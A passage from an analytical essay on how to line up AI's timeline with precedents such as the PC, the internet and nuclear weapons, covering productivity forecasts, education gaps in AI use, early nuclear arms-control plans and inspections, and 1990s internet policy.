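| GPT-2, 2019 | first PCs, 1977 | 12 and 16 | 2031 | 2035 |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | first PCs, 1977 | 12 and 16 | 2034 | 2038 |

If an investor moves only AI's start, to 2019, the forecast puts the gains three years sooner, in 2027, even though he has learned nothing new about AI or computers. If he also moves the PC's start, to 1977, the two changes almost cancel out. The forecast is then one year off the original, because the PC's start moved by four years and AI's by three.

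The second row of the table breaks the rule that paired events should be alike, however one compares AI with the PC, because it matches a model for programmers with a computer that became the office standard. The last row is correct for anyone who thinks ChatGPT was to AI what the Apple II was to the PC, although it can look like the reverse mistake. A forecast by this method should therefore give a range of about 2030 to 2034 for the first gains.

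A more basic problem with the forecast is that Peng's eight and 12 years start when an industry invests in ICT, not in 1981. *从创新到生产力爆发的“时滞”*, an article by Zhao Ying (赵颖) on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives a fuller account of Peng's note. It shows that Peng compared industries, which invested at different times, and measured what happened after ICT investment rose by one percentage point as a share of an industry's capital stock. The years 1989 and 1993 are Lichtenberg's interpretation of her result, not dates she found in the history of the PC.

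The matching event for AI would then be the year an industry began to invest heavily. If insurers did so in 2024 (an invented date), their gains would become clear around 2032 and peak around 2036. An industry that waited until 2028 would see its gains four years later than insurers. Across the economy, gains would become clear over a long period rather than in a single year, as each industry reached the eighth year after it began investing heavily.

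One of the figures in the note does start from the PC's launch in 1981. American productivity growth picked up about 15 years later, in the second half of the 1990s. Adding 15 years to ChatGPT's launch gives 2037. Starting from the first PCs and GPT-2 instead gives 2038, so the forecast hardly depends on which pair of comparable events one uses. Both dates are considerably later than 2030, which a reader of the Fortune article could easily take as the start of a general boom.

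Even with carefully chosen starting dates, comparing two technologies at the same age assumes that they move at the same pace. Bick and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. Early computer users had to buy expensive hardware, and early internet users needed a modem and a contract with a service provider, but anyone with a phone or a computer can try ChatGPT for free and without technical skill. AI could spread quickly because the PC and the internet had already spread. Matching by age is therefore a poor rule for questions about exposure, such as how many people a faulty product could hurt, but it works better for questions about reorganisation, where cheap access helps less.

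### Equal level of use

Matching by equal level of use means finding the year in which the precedent had the same share of users as AI has today. This assumes that the number of people using a technology shapes the problem more than the technology's age does. That is often true of harm to consumers, and of inequality between users and non-users.

Watanabe (2026), in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, applies this rule to Europe. He used surveys by the European Union's statistical office, which has asked people aged 16 to 74 about the internet since 2002 and about generative AI since 2025. For each country, he took the share of people who had used generative AI in the previous three months and found the year in which internet use had been closest to it, accepting a match only if the two shares were within five percentage points. He then compared the two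 technologies by the gap in use between people with a university-level education and people who had not gone beyond lower secondary school.

Spain is a typical case. In 2025, 37.9% of Spaniards used generative AI, close to the 36.6% who used the internet in 2003. Among the highly educated, 50.6% used AI, compared with 20.2% of the least educated, a gap of about 30 points. For the internet in 2003, the gap was about 56 points.

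Watanabe could match 16 of 35 countries. In 15 of them, the percentage-point gap in use between highly educated people and the least educated was smaller for AI than for the internet at the matched date. The median gap was 28.6 points for AI and 56.4 for the internet. In the median country, highly educated people were about 2.8 times as likely as the least educated to use AI, compared with 3.9 times for the internet.

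The result holds up fairly well in percentage points but not in ratios. When Watanabe left out the five countries that he had matched to their first internet figure, the ratio was still smaller for AI in nine of the remaining 11, but that was no longer enough to rule out chance by his own test. The size of the difference in points is also uncertain. It shrank to 10 or 11 points when he adjusted for changes in the population's educational make-up, which he could do for only seven or eight countries.

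Teenagers may explain part of the small gap. The survey classifies people by the schooling they have completed, so a 17-year-old who uses a chatbot for homework counts as having little education. This would help explain why the least educated in Czechia, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were more likely to use AI than the population as a whole. But Watanabe also found a smaller percentage-point gap for AI when comparing only people aged 25 to 54, so teenagers can't be the whole explanation.

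The smaller education gap seems specific to generative AI, or at least not shared by every digital service that came after the internet. If the gap were smaller simply because people were already used to screens, internet banking would probably show a smaller gap too. Watanabe matched internet banking to the early internet in the same way and found no clear difference in points. In ratios, the gap was larger for banking in 12 of 15 countries.

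The rule works only where surveys began early enough. Watanabe couldn't match 12 EU members, including Germany, France and Sweden, because more people there were already online in the first year with usable figures than use AI today. The study therefore leaves out most of the places where the internet spread first, and Watanabe warns against extending the result to the EU as a whole. He had also seen some of the data before settling on his method, so the result deserves a second study by someone who hasn't.

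Comparing AI and the internet at the same age would have addressed a different question. ChatGPT was between two and three years old in 2025, which corresponds to 1997 or 1998 for the internet, counting from 1995. Far fewer Spaniards were online then than in 2003, and low use limits how wide a gap in percentage points can be. Suppose that 5% of a country is online and that a fifth of its people are highly educated. Even if every user were highly educated, only 25% of highly educated people would be online, so the gap could not exceed 25 points. At equal age, AI might well have looked more unequal than the internet merely because more people used it.

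Bick and colleagues compared education gaps in the use of AI and the PC at similar ages of each technology, and found them much alike. Three years after the IBM PC came out, about 42% of American workers with a degree used a computer at work, against 20% of those without one. The shares for AI after two years were nearly the same. This doesn't contradict Watanabe, who studied a different precedent on a different continent. The comparison also happens to satisfy both rules, since overall use at work at those ages was similar, at 25% for the PC and 28% for AI. Policy makers can put more trust in a similarity that holds both at similar ages and at similar levels of use.

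Matching the timelines by equal use also has a weakness, because it ignores how little time has passed. Internet use in Spain took eight years from 1995 to reach the level that AI reached in about three. If the legislator drafting a liability law compared AI today with Spain's internet in 2003, the number of users would match, but Spanish courts had already had eight years of internet disputes by then. He would again need a second, earlier year for the legal questions.

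The measure of use can also mislead, because Watanabe's data count occasional and daily users equally. The rule makes no sense for precedents that the public never used, such as nuclear weapons.

### A similar event or situation

Matching by age works hardly better for nuclear weapons. AI in November 2026, four years after ChatGPT, would correspond to August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, when the first Soviet test ended the American monopoly. This doesn't imply that an AI monopoly must end this winter, because the timing of the Soviet test depended on a large state programme and good spies rather than on the time since Hiroshima.

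Ferguson matches situations in which one country has a dangerous capability and its rival doesn't. The assumption behind this rule is that similar circumstances push people towards similar choices, whatever the age of the technology and however many people use it. The rule suits decisions about rivalry and bargaining, such as whether to impose export controls. It also lets an analyst use a precedent for which nobody kept statistics.

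The rule's weakness is that it leaves too much freedom to decide what counts as similar. Almost any two moments are alike if described vaguely enough, and "a time of rapid change" fits most years since 1800. A comparison that matches superintelligence to the first atomic test and counts backwards also relies on a similar event, but the AI event has not happened yet.

Goldman Sachs' *What the booms in electricity and internet show about AI* shows that the rule for lining up two timelines can be very different from counting years. Two of the bank's researchers, Dominic Wilson and Vickie Chang, looked for earlier periods that investors could learn from. They judged the productivity booms of 1919 to 1929 and 1996 to 2005 most comparable to the present adoption of AI. They mention complications in both, including the return to a peacetime economy after the First World War and the financial crises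 in emerging markets in the late 1990s. They find the later boom easier to study because it left more data.

Lichtenberg's count, drawn from Peng's work at the same bank, matches AI in 2026 to the PC in 1985, more than ten years before that boom. This puts AI in the early, disappointing years of the PC timeline, while Wilson and Chang's comparison puts it beside a period of strong growth. The comparisons serve different purposes, since Wilson and Chang were interested in financial markets and Peng in productivity statistics. Stock prices can rise on hopes of a productivity boom long before the boom arrives.

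The match with 1996 is a flawed guide to productivity, however. Those years count as a boom because productivity grew quickly, which economists established from later data. Anyone who says that AI's present resembles them is assuming that AI will soon raise productivity, which is the question at issue. An analyst who compares the present with the eve of the dot-com crash similarly assumes that a crash is coming.

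The solution is to describe the situation by conditions that people could observe at the time and that plausibly caused the outcome. Lichtenberg and Zhao's accounts of Peng's note supply three candidates for the late 1990s. Chips and telecommunications equipment became much cheaper once competition increased. Enough people came to have the internet and mobile phones for each new user to benefit. Firms also began to spend heavily on reorganising their work, after this spending had lagged about ten years behind their purchases of computers. Peng's note estimates that firms had to spend at least $1.70 on software, data systems and reorganisation for every dollar they spent on ICT hardware.

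On cost, AI today looks at least as far along as PCs were in the late 1990s, because the price of using a model has fallen faster than the price of a PC did. The second condition matters less for AI, since a firm can profit from it even if its neighbours don't use it. On reorganisation, AI looks closer to where ICT was in the 1980s. Investment in AI hardware is rising faster than ICT investment did at the comparable stage, but by Peng's measure firms are investing more slowly in redesigning their work than they did in the 1990s. Official statistics may miss some of that spending. A survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta implies that American firms will spend about $280 billion in 2026 on software, training and other intangible investments related to AI. If Peng is right that reorganisation was the main bottleneck last time, an economist who wants to know whether AI has reached the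 equivalent of 1996 should watch this intangible spending more closely than the number of users or the years since ChatGPT.

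## Nuclear technology in 1939, 1946, 1957 and after 1968

A comparison of AI with nuclear weapons has to be based on similar situations, because the weapons never had users to count. The situation changed several times in 30 years. In early 1939 a bomb was an idea among physicists. By 1946 one country had built it and was offering to give it up under certain conditions. In 1957 three countries had the bomb, the first commercial power stations were opening, and a new international agency had almost no powers. After 1968 most governments promised never to build a bomb and agreed to let inspectors check.

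An analyst who compares AI today with any of these years has to set aside what she knows about the later ones. Diplomats in 1946 didn't know that the Soviet Union would test a bomb three years later, and many expected it to take much longer.

### 1933 to 1945: an idea, then a secret project

Leó Szilárd had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, when nobody knew of an element that could sustain one. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, he patented the idea by 1934 with explosives in mind, and by 1936 he persuaded the British military to keep the patent secret. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission at the end of 1938. Szilárd then asked physicists in several countries to stop publishing their results on it. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused, and in the spring of 1939 it published evidence that fission releases enough neutrons to sustain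 a chain reaction.

In 1939 nobody had nuclear technology, though laboratories in several countries could repeat the basic fission experiment. Scientists could calculate the potential harm, but none had yet occurred. An inspector would have had little to look for, because the apparatus fitted on a bench. The only rules were promises that scientists made to each other.

People have cited Szilárd as someone who foresaw a disruptive technology years ahead and managed to make it less dangerous. *New report* (2015) explains that Katja Grace investigated that claim for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. According to Hatz, she found that his campaign, despite its limited success, probably helped bring about later, stricter censorship and made physicists more aware of what their work could lead to. Secrecy also drew Soviet attention to the research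 when, in 1942, the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

The comparison with 1939 suits AI research that a laboratory has not yet turned into a working model, because withholding a result can still make a difference at that stage. It hardly applies to AI that is already on sale.

Ord (2022) covers the following years in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. He warns a developer that is ahead against planning to stop just short of a dangerous system and only then using its lead to work on safety. He expects key ideas to leak from such a developer about as fast as they leaked from the Manhattan Project, even if the developer's security is as tight as the project's was, so most of the lead would be gone.

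The Soviet Union still needed four years after Hiroshima to build a bomb. Its spies had supplied the ideas, but in 1946 its engineers were struggling to build their first experimental reactor and to separate uranium on a large scale. Ord's warning is therefore strongest where an AI developer's lead rests on ideas, and weaker where it rests on chips and data centres that a rival can't get. He recommends reading the history as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land" and warns against using it as a map.

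*Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb* draws a different lesson from the same years. It supposes that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have arrived some years later, in several countries at about the same time, and infers that pauses in AI development probably won't matter in the long run. Nobody can check this guess. Even if it is right, a delay of several years would have mattered a great deal to the people of Hiroshima, because the war would have ended before the first bomb was built.

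The Manhattan Project began because its founders feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Germany gave up on a large-scale effort in 1942, but the Allies didn't find out until late 1944, and the project carried on. People who want a Manhattan Project for AI, or who compare AI today with 1942, should therefore ask how much they know about the rival's programme.

### 1945 to 1949: one owner, and an offer to share

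After August 1945 everyone could see what the bomb did. Only the United States had any bombs, and it had fewer than 20 as late as 1947. There were no international rules on nuclear technology. Inspectors could in principle have found uranium mines and the huge plants that processed the ore, but the Soviet Union did not let foreigners look for them.

Officials and scientists tried to write plans for international control of nuclear technology. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) is the fullest study of their efforts with AI in mind. The early proposals lacked detail. In 1944 Niels Bohr called for openness and international control without explaining how control would work. The same year, two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised that other countries could catch up within four years, and suggested free exchange of scientific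 information with international inspections. In November 1945 Bush added a sequence of stages, with the United States turning its bombs to peaceful uses only in the last.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, written mainly by consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, went much further. It concluded that inspections would never be enough while states ran their own uranium mines and enrichment plants. It proposed that a United Nations agency own and run everything that could lead to a bomb. The agency would supply governments with nuclear fuel that had been "denatured" so that nobody could make a weapon from it, though this turned out to be technically impossible. It would also spread its plants across many countries, so that if the arrangement collapsed, each side would have some on its own territory when a new arms race began.

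President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan at the United Nations, and Baruch rewrote it. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered within days with his own plan.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report, March 1946 | Baruch Plan, June 1946 | Gromyko Plan, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines and refineries | UN agency owns and runs them | private industry runs them, under inspection or licence | states keep them |
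| Plants that could make a bomb | UN agency owns and runs them | UN agency owns or manages them | states keep them and promise not to make weapons |
| American bombs | handed over late in a series of stages | given up late, after a survey of Soviet resources | destroyed within three months |
| Violations | each side has plants on its own soil if the system fails | swift punishment, with no veto in the Security Council | each state punishes its own citizens, and the veto stays |

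The order of the steps was a major reason the talks failed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would first have to reveal its uranium and its facilities while the Americans went on making bombs. If the United States then withdrew, it would have lost almost nothing and learned a great deal. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out at the time that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of its research and American ignorance of its uranium, and that the plan asked it to give up both before the United States had decided whether to go ahead. Gromyko's plan put the risk on the United States instead, which would have had to disarm within three months with no reliable way to find out whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

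Zaidi and Dafoe think that better diplomacy would not have saved the negotiations. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to the Soviets like a way to choose targets for an air raid. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and disliked having foreign inspectors in the country. Many American officials gave the negotiations only lukewarm support because they relied on the bomb to protect Europe from the much larger Soviet army. They also thought they had plenty of time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked both good uranium and the industry to use it.

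By the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for show. The UN commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that only very different circumstances could have produced a deal. For example, Stalin might have died in 1945, or the two sides might have had roughly equal military power, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find.

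People draw opposite conclusions about AI from this failure. In one of the articles Hatz reviewed, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager revive the idea of international control because they think emerging technologies may need something equally ambitious. The blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) concludes that a single powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology may be far less workable than an agency with limited, targeted powers, such as the one founded in 1957.

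*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, treats the standoff of mutual assured destruction as a consequence of the plan's failure. This gives the plan too much credit, because the Soviet bomb programme was already under way, and Zaidi and Dafoe suspect that even a signed agreement would have broken down quickly. For every year in this history, their advice is to study how people reasoned and reacted more than how things turned out, because the early nuclear age happened only once and one large shock could have changed its course. For example, American officials became so attached to abolishing the veto that they couldn't compromise on it, although critics pointed out that a veto would hardly matter once someone broke the treaty, since the other states could go to war anyway. AI negotiators could make the same mistake whether or not their talks are bound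 to fail.

### 1953 to 1957: sharing the peaceful atom

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower said that the American nuclear monopoly was over and proposed an international agency for atomic energy. Governments would contribute uranium from their stocks, and the agency would make it available for medicine, farming and electricity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, 12 years after Hiroshima.

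By then Britain had the bomb too, and the superpowers had the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The public had learned about radioactive fallout in 1954, when an American test in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In October 1957 a reactor caught fire at Windscale in England. The agency's safeguards were inspections and accounting to check that nobody diverted nuclear material to weapons. Reactors and their fuel were easy enough to inspect, but the safeguards covered only projects the agency had helped with and those that governments chose to submit. They did not cover the superpowers' weapons programmes.

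Sam Altman and others who want an IAEA for AI often imagine an agency much stronger than the IAEA was in 1957. Röhrlich points out that the IAEA was more than a response to Hiroshima. She writes that Eisenhower wanted to limit the spread of the bomb, but also to make nuclear technology respectable despite its risks, turn public attention away from the bomb, and shape the postwar order. An AI agency could likewise come from both fear and ambition, and its founders would not need to agree on how dangerous AI is.

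She also points out that the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear energy has been disputed, although people often say that nuclear energy has a clear line and AI has none. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were arguments about where the line lay. Governments drew it through long negotiation and settled for controls that enough of them would accept, even when stricter ones were available.

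Attempts to control weapons directly failed in these years. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American defence research organisation CNA, covers two of them. In July 1955 Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", which would have let each superpower fly over the other's territory to check for war preparations. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal two weeks later. In 1958 the two countries stopped testing nuclear weapons, but the pause had no treaty behind it and broke down in 1961. Sharing reactors was much easier to agree on than opening up military secrets.

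Cullen O'Keefe modeled his 2024 proposal "Chips for Peace", which Hatz describes, on the Eisenhower years. Countries that joined would regulate their frontier AI, share the benefits widely, and together restrict advanced chips and other essential inputs for countries that stayed out. This is stricter than Atoms for Peace, which spread the technology first and tightened the controls later. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor and the United States agreed to supply heavy water for it, on the understanding that the uses would be peaceful, but India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974. The restrictions in O'Keefe's proposal resemble the export controls that supplier countries wrote after that test. Someone who wants to share AI on the terms of 1957 should therefore ask whether a country could later turn what it receives to military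 use.

The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) also begins with Eisenhower's speech, but concludes that the United States needs clear federal rules to keep its lead and manage the spread of AI. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, passed a few months after the speech, is a better precedent for the domestic part of that advice because it let private companies own reactors under a federal licence. Before then the government had owned them all, so 1953 is a poor match for the AI industry, which private companies built from the start.

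A legislator drafting a liability law for AI would find 1957 useful because Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that year. Insurers would not cover the full cost of a nuclear accident, and companies would not build reactors without cover. Congress therefore required the operator of a large reactor to carry $60 million of private insurance, promised up to $500 million of public money on top, and capped total liability at the sum of the two. Hatz's review includes a 2024 paper in which Cristian Trout looks to nuclear liability law for ways to cover catastrophic losses from AI. Congress passed the act before any commercial reactor had caused a disaster, so the precedent fits harms that people fear but have not yet seen. It is less useful for the injuries that chatbot users already allege, because those claimants need a way to prove who caused what.

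### 1968 and after: the treaty and its inspectors

In the early 1960s Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, expected the bomb to spread quickly. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, he listed eight countries that might have it by 1973, among them Sweden, Japan and Australia. He also warned that many more could follow as the cost fell by a factor of two to five. The superpowers disliked this prospect enough to work together, and serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965.

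The United States had been considering a shared nuclear force for its NATO allies, and the Soviet Union refused to sign any treaty that might give West Germany a share of control over nuclear weapons. In the compromise, the United States dropped the shared force but kept its existing arrangements, under which allied aircraft could carry American bombs in a war but the United States controlled the bombs until then. CNA counts this compromise as the one success among its three cases. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima, and came into force in March 1970.

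The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty set up a bargain between two groups of states. Those that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep it, but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and not to help anyone else get one. All the others promised not to build or acquire one. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology and could expect help with it. They also had to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, which the agency had lacked in 1957.

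Even then, the treaty of 1970 was weaker than people usually imagine. France and China, which both had the bomb, joined only in 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. The treaty's initial term was 25 years, and its members made it permanent only in 1995.

The biggest weakness was that inspectors checked the material and sites that a government had declared, and had little power to look elsewhere. Iraq had joined the treaty, and inspectors visited its main nuclear centre regularly. They discovered only after the Gulf War of 1991 that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at that same centre. One of the programme's methods used giant magnets, as the Manhattan Project had, and experts had long dismissed that method as obsolete.

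The agency responded with the Additional Protocol in 1997, almost 52 years after Hiroshima. The protocol is still voluntary, but a government that signs it must report on much more of its nuclear industry, from uranium mines to the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can also visit undeclared places at short notice and take dust and soil samples that may reveal hidden work.

"Inspections like those for nuclear weapons" could therefore mean at least three systems. Under the 1957 rules, an AI company or country would choose which of its projects to open to inspectors. Under the 1970 rules, it would declare all its large data centres, and inspectors would check the declaration. Under the 1997 rules, inspectors could also search for undeclared data centres. Mauricio Baker, who studied nuclear verification for lessons on AI treaties, is fairly hopeful that inspections could work for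 AI if they focused on hardware and if work on the methods began early. The case of Iraq suggests that inspections should cover older chips too, because a patient developer may be able to do with many of them what others do with a few new ones.

Boudreaux and colleagues, in a study for the research institute RAND, stress mutual vulnerability, which explains much of why the superpowers reached an agreement in 1968 but not in 1946. According to Hatz's summary, they conclude that a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of "AI stability" and of what they would gain from restraint. Their explanation leaves out that the 1968 treaty required much less of the superpowers. It let them keep the bomb and placed most of the burden on other countries, whereas the Baruch Plan would have required them to give the bomb up.

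*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, borrows its vocabulary from the same period. It introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a threat of sabotage, which it combines with efforts to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors and to make the United States more competitive. Deterrence in the late 1960s worked because each side had missiles that would survive a first strike, so neither could gain by attacking. The paper's threat is meant to stop someone from acquiring a weapon in the first place. Its closest nuclear parallel is the American debate of the late 1940s about bombing Soviet nuclear plants before they produced anything, so the situation looks more like that early, unstable rivalry than the mature one of the late 1960s.

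Domestic regulators can compare AI with an even later stage. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, as Ferguson mentions, every American nuclear utility joined a new industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its members inspect one another's plants, backed by a federal regulator. The model depends on companies believing that one firm's accident could ruin them all, as nuclear companies had just learned from Three Mile Island.

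### Do Ferguson's three dates fit together?

Ferguson bases his picture of the present on the years 1945 to 1949, his crisis on the period around 1960, and his remedy on the late 1960s. Drawing on several dates is fine as long as the crisis and the remedy are possible in the situation he starts from.

He fears that China will move against Taiwan before the United States can use its lead in AI for a crippling cyberattack. China could do so without invading, by announcing that it was going to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and daring the Americans to object. He compares this to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when both sides had hydrogen bombs and drew back for fear of them.

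The monopoly years had a crisis that looks much more like the one he describes. In June 1948 the Soviet Union, which had no bomb, closed the roads and railways to West Berlin, leaving the Americans to choose between giving way and shooting first. They and their allies flew in supplies for 11 months until Stalin lifted the blockade. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, the superpowers had a hotline and a treaty banning most nuclear tests, but the Berlin crisis led to no arms agreement. The Western allies founded NATO during the blockade, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb three months after it ended. If 2026 resembles the monopoly years, a crisis over Taiwan might well speed up the race.

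Ferguson could correctly reply that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so a clash over Taiwan would be as dangerous as the one over Cuba. But this undermines his comparison with the 1940s, because the country that is behind in AI can still destroy American cities. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even AI as capable as people would overturn this mutual nuclear vulnerability. If he is right, China is much safer today than the Soviet Union was in 1946, and has less reason to strike first or to bargain out of fear.

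Ferguson wants the United States and China to use their "duopoly on advanced AI" to stop models like Mythos from spreading, but by his own account China had no such model when he wrote. The 1968 treaty let both superpowers keep their nuclear weapons, whereas an agreement in June 2026 to stop the spread of Mythos-level models would have denied them to China. Beijing would probably have viewed it as Moscow viewed the Baruch Plan.

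If the negotiators wait until China catches up, the objection disappears, but the agreement may no longer serve its purpose. Anthropic's estimate of six to 18 months covers open-source models and uncontrolled actors as well as foreign governments, so criminals might have the capability almost as soon as China does. The nuclear powers had far more time. Nearly 19 years passed between the first Soviet test and the signing of the treaty, and only Britain, France and China joined the nuclear club in between. Ferguson's idea would work better as a rule for each new level of capability, agreed before anyone reaches it, than as a rule for Mythos.

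His remaining claim is that China, unlike the Soviet Union, has a reason to negotiate now because it is behind and exposed to an American attack. But the Soviet Union was exposed too. Zaidi and Dafoe list American generals and newspaper columnists who wanted to use force before the Soviet Union got the bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a former pacifist, wanted to threaten war. Stalin responded by building his own bomb. Soviet weakness made negotiation riskier for him, because inspectors would have shown the Americans where to strike.

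Ferguson thinks the difference is in Washington, where he sees much less self-restraint than Truman showed. Some of Truman's restraint came from circumstances. Zaidi and Dafoe put much weight on a public that was tired of war and wanted its soldiers home, and the Americans also had few bombs to use. More importantly, a reckless United States gives China as much reason to distrust an agreement as to want one.

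Events between Ferguson's dates support him better. The Soviet Union signed the test ban of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 while the United States still had several times as many warheads. Neither agreement stopped it from catching up, because the test ban allowed underground tests and the 1968 treaty restrained other countries. It had earlier rejected the Baruch Plan and Open Skies, which would have exposed its secrets while it was weak, and it accepted limits on its missiles only in 1972, when it had about as many as the Americans. So a country that is behind may well sign an agreement if the agreement leaves it free to catch up.

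Part of Ferguson's proposal for AI would pass that test. He wants the American companies to commit to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, because criminals are certain to use them. The United States and China could agree to apply the same rule to both countries' companies while each continued its own research. An agreement that held China at its present level would fail the test, as would any agreement based on locking in an American lead of 12 to 24 months, a goal Anthropic set out in May 2026 and Ferguson quotes.

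In July 2025, while China was behind in AI, its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute, finds the substance of the proposal familiar and thinks the aim was to create the institution itself. The events of 1946 give that suspicion some support, since both superpowers proposed plans for international control that suited themselves. China's proposal supports Ferguson's view that it would negotiate, but a deal would still depend on what the Americans asked it to give up.

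The policies that people draw from each date follow from the features in the middle column:

| Date | Main features | Policy suggested for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | an idea in several countries' laboratories; harm only calculated; little to inspect; no rules beyond scientists' promises | hold back dangerous results |
| 1942 to 1945 | secret state project; spies inside it; rival's progress unknown | start safety work early and don't count on secrecy; or, for those who stress the race, a national crash programme |
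| 1946 | one owner with few bombs; two cities destroyed; a closed rival; no international rules | international ownership of the dangerous parts; or, as a warning, no plan that locks in one country's lead |
| 1957, 12 years after Hiroshima | three owners; known danger from fallout; power stations opening; inspection of chosen projects | share benefits in return for controls; license companies and insure them against disaster |
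| 1968 to 1970, 23 to 25 years after | five owners; superpowers vulnerable to each other; inspection of all declared peaceful material in member states without the bomb | leading powers jointly stop further spread; deterrence between them |
| 1997, almost 52 years after | a cheat discovered in Iraq; inspectors can look for undeclared sites where governments consent | search for hidden data centres as well as checking declared ones |

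## The internet in 1995, in 1999 and after 2016

By 2000 about half of American adults used the internet, and private companies ran it. Commercial AI looks more like that than like a secret weapons programme, so American politicians often compare AI to the internet when they argue about domestic AI law. They don't all mean the same period. In 1995 the internet was a small market with hardly any law of its own. In 1999 internet stocks were in a boom that was about to end. After 2016 a few platforms with enormous numbers of users dominated the internet, and governments were trying to limit the harm.

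### 1995 to 1997: a small market and a deliberate choice

By 1995 the internet was about two decades old. Vermeer dates its birth to 1974, when two engineers published the protocol through which separate networks exchange data. Public money paid for much of the early work. In the 1980s the National Science Foundation managed a backbone network, NSFNET, and encouraged the regional networks attached to it to find commercial customers. In 1995 the foundation stopped funding the backbone, and private companies took over.

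About one American adult in seven was online in 1995. That August, Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold shares to the public. The company was 16 months old and had not yet made a profit, but its share price doubled on the first day. People already worried about pornography, fraud and privacy online, though with so few users the harm could not be large.

Congress passed Section 230 in February 1996, as part of the Telecommunications Act, to undo the effect of two court rulings that had made online companies safer if they never looked at what their users wrote. In 1991 a federal judge had found that the online service CompuServe was not responsible for a defamatory newsletter, because it hadn't reviewed the text. In 1995 a New York court treated its competitor Prodigy as the publisher of a user's post, because Prodigy did remove offensive messages. Under Section 230, a website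 is not the publisher of what other people post on it, and it can take posts down in good faith without losing that protection. The law doesn't shield websites from federal criminal law or copyright claims, but it overrides state laws that conflict with it.

In July 1997 the Clinton White House published its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, which called for the private sector to lead and for governments to avoid undue restrictions and new taxes. Where governments had to act, they were to keep the rules predictable, minimal, consistent and simple. One reason was that officials thought rules tied to a particular technology would probably be out of date before they took effect. President Clinton directed federal agencies to follow these principles (White House, *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents*, 1997).

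People who cite the Framework today tend to leave out its conditions. The administration preferred to let companies protect privacy themselves, but wrote that it would "reevaluate this policy" if they failed. It warned that collecting data from children might require government action, and Congress passed a law on the subject the following year. The administration also accepted that states, as well as the national government, might have to write some of the rules.

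### 1999 to 2000: too much fibre

*Everyone’s wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop* (Smith, 2025) describes how investors in the late 1990s valued internet companies by website traffic instead of profits. The online pet shop Pets.com spent $300 million in 268 days and then collapsed. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates from about 4.7% in early 1999 to 6.5% in May 2000, which made safe bonds more attractive than risky shares. The Nasdaq index, which included most of the technology companies, peaked in March 2000 and lost almost 80% of its value by October 2002.

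Telecommunications companies had also laid more than 80 million miles of optical fibre across the United States. Many relied on a claim by one of them, WorldCom, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic grows almost 2,000-fold if it doubles every 100 days, but only eightfold if it doubles every year. A company that built for the first figure would have had nearly 250 times the capacity it needed. Four years after the crash, at least 85% of the fibre from the 1990s was still unused.

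The crash hurt investors and employees far more than users, whose numbers kept rising. It also didn't lead to much new law on what websites could do. Someone who compares AI with 1999 is therefore usually giving advice about money, such as how much to spend on data centres, and the comparison is of little help to a legislator worried about chatbots and children.

### After 2016: few companies and many complaints

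By 2016 nearly nine in ten American adults were online. Google and Facebook together soon took more than half of American spending on online advertising, and in 2017 Facebook passed two billion monthly users. Russian operatives used social networks to interfere in the 2016 US election. In 2018, newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Researchers still disagree about other harms, including how far social media has damaged teenagers' mental health.

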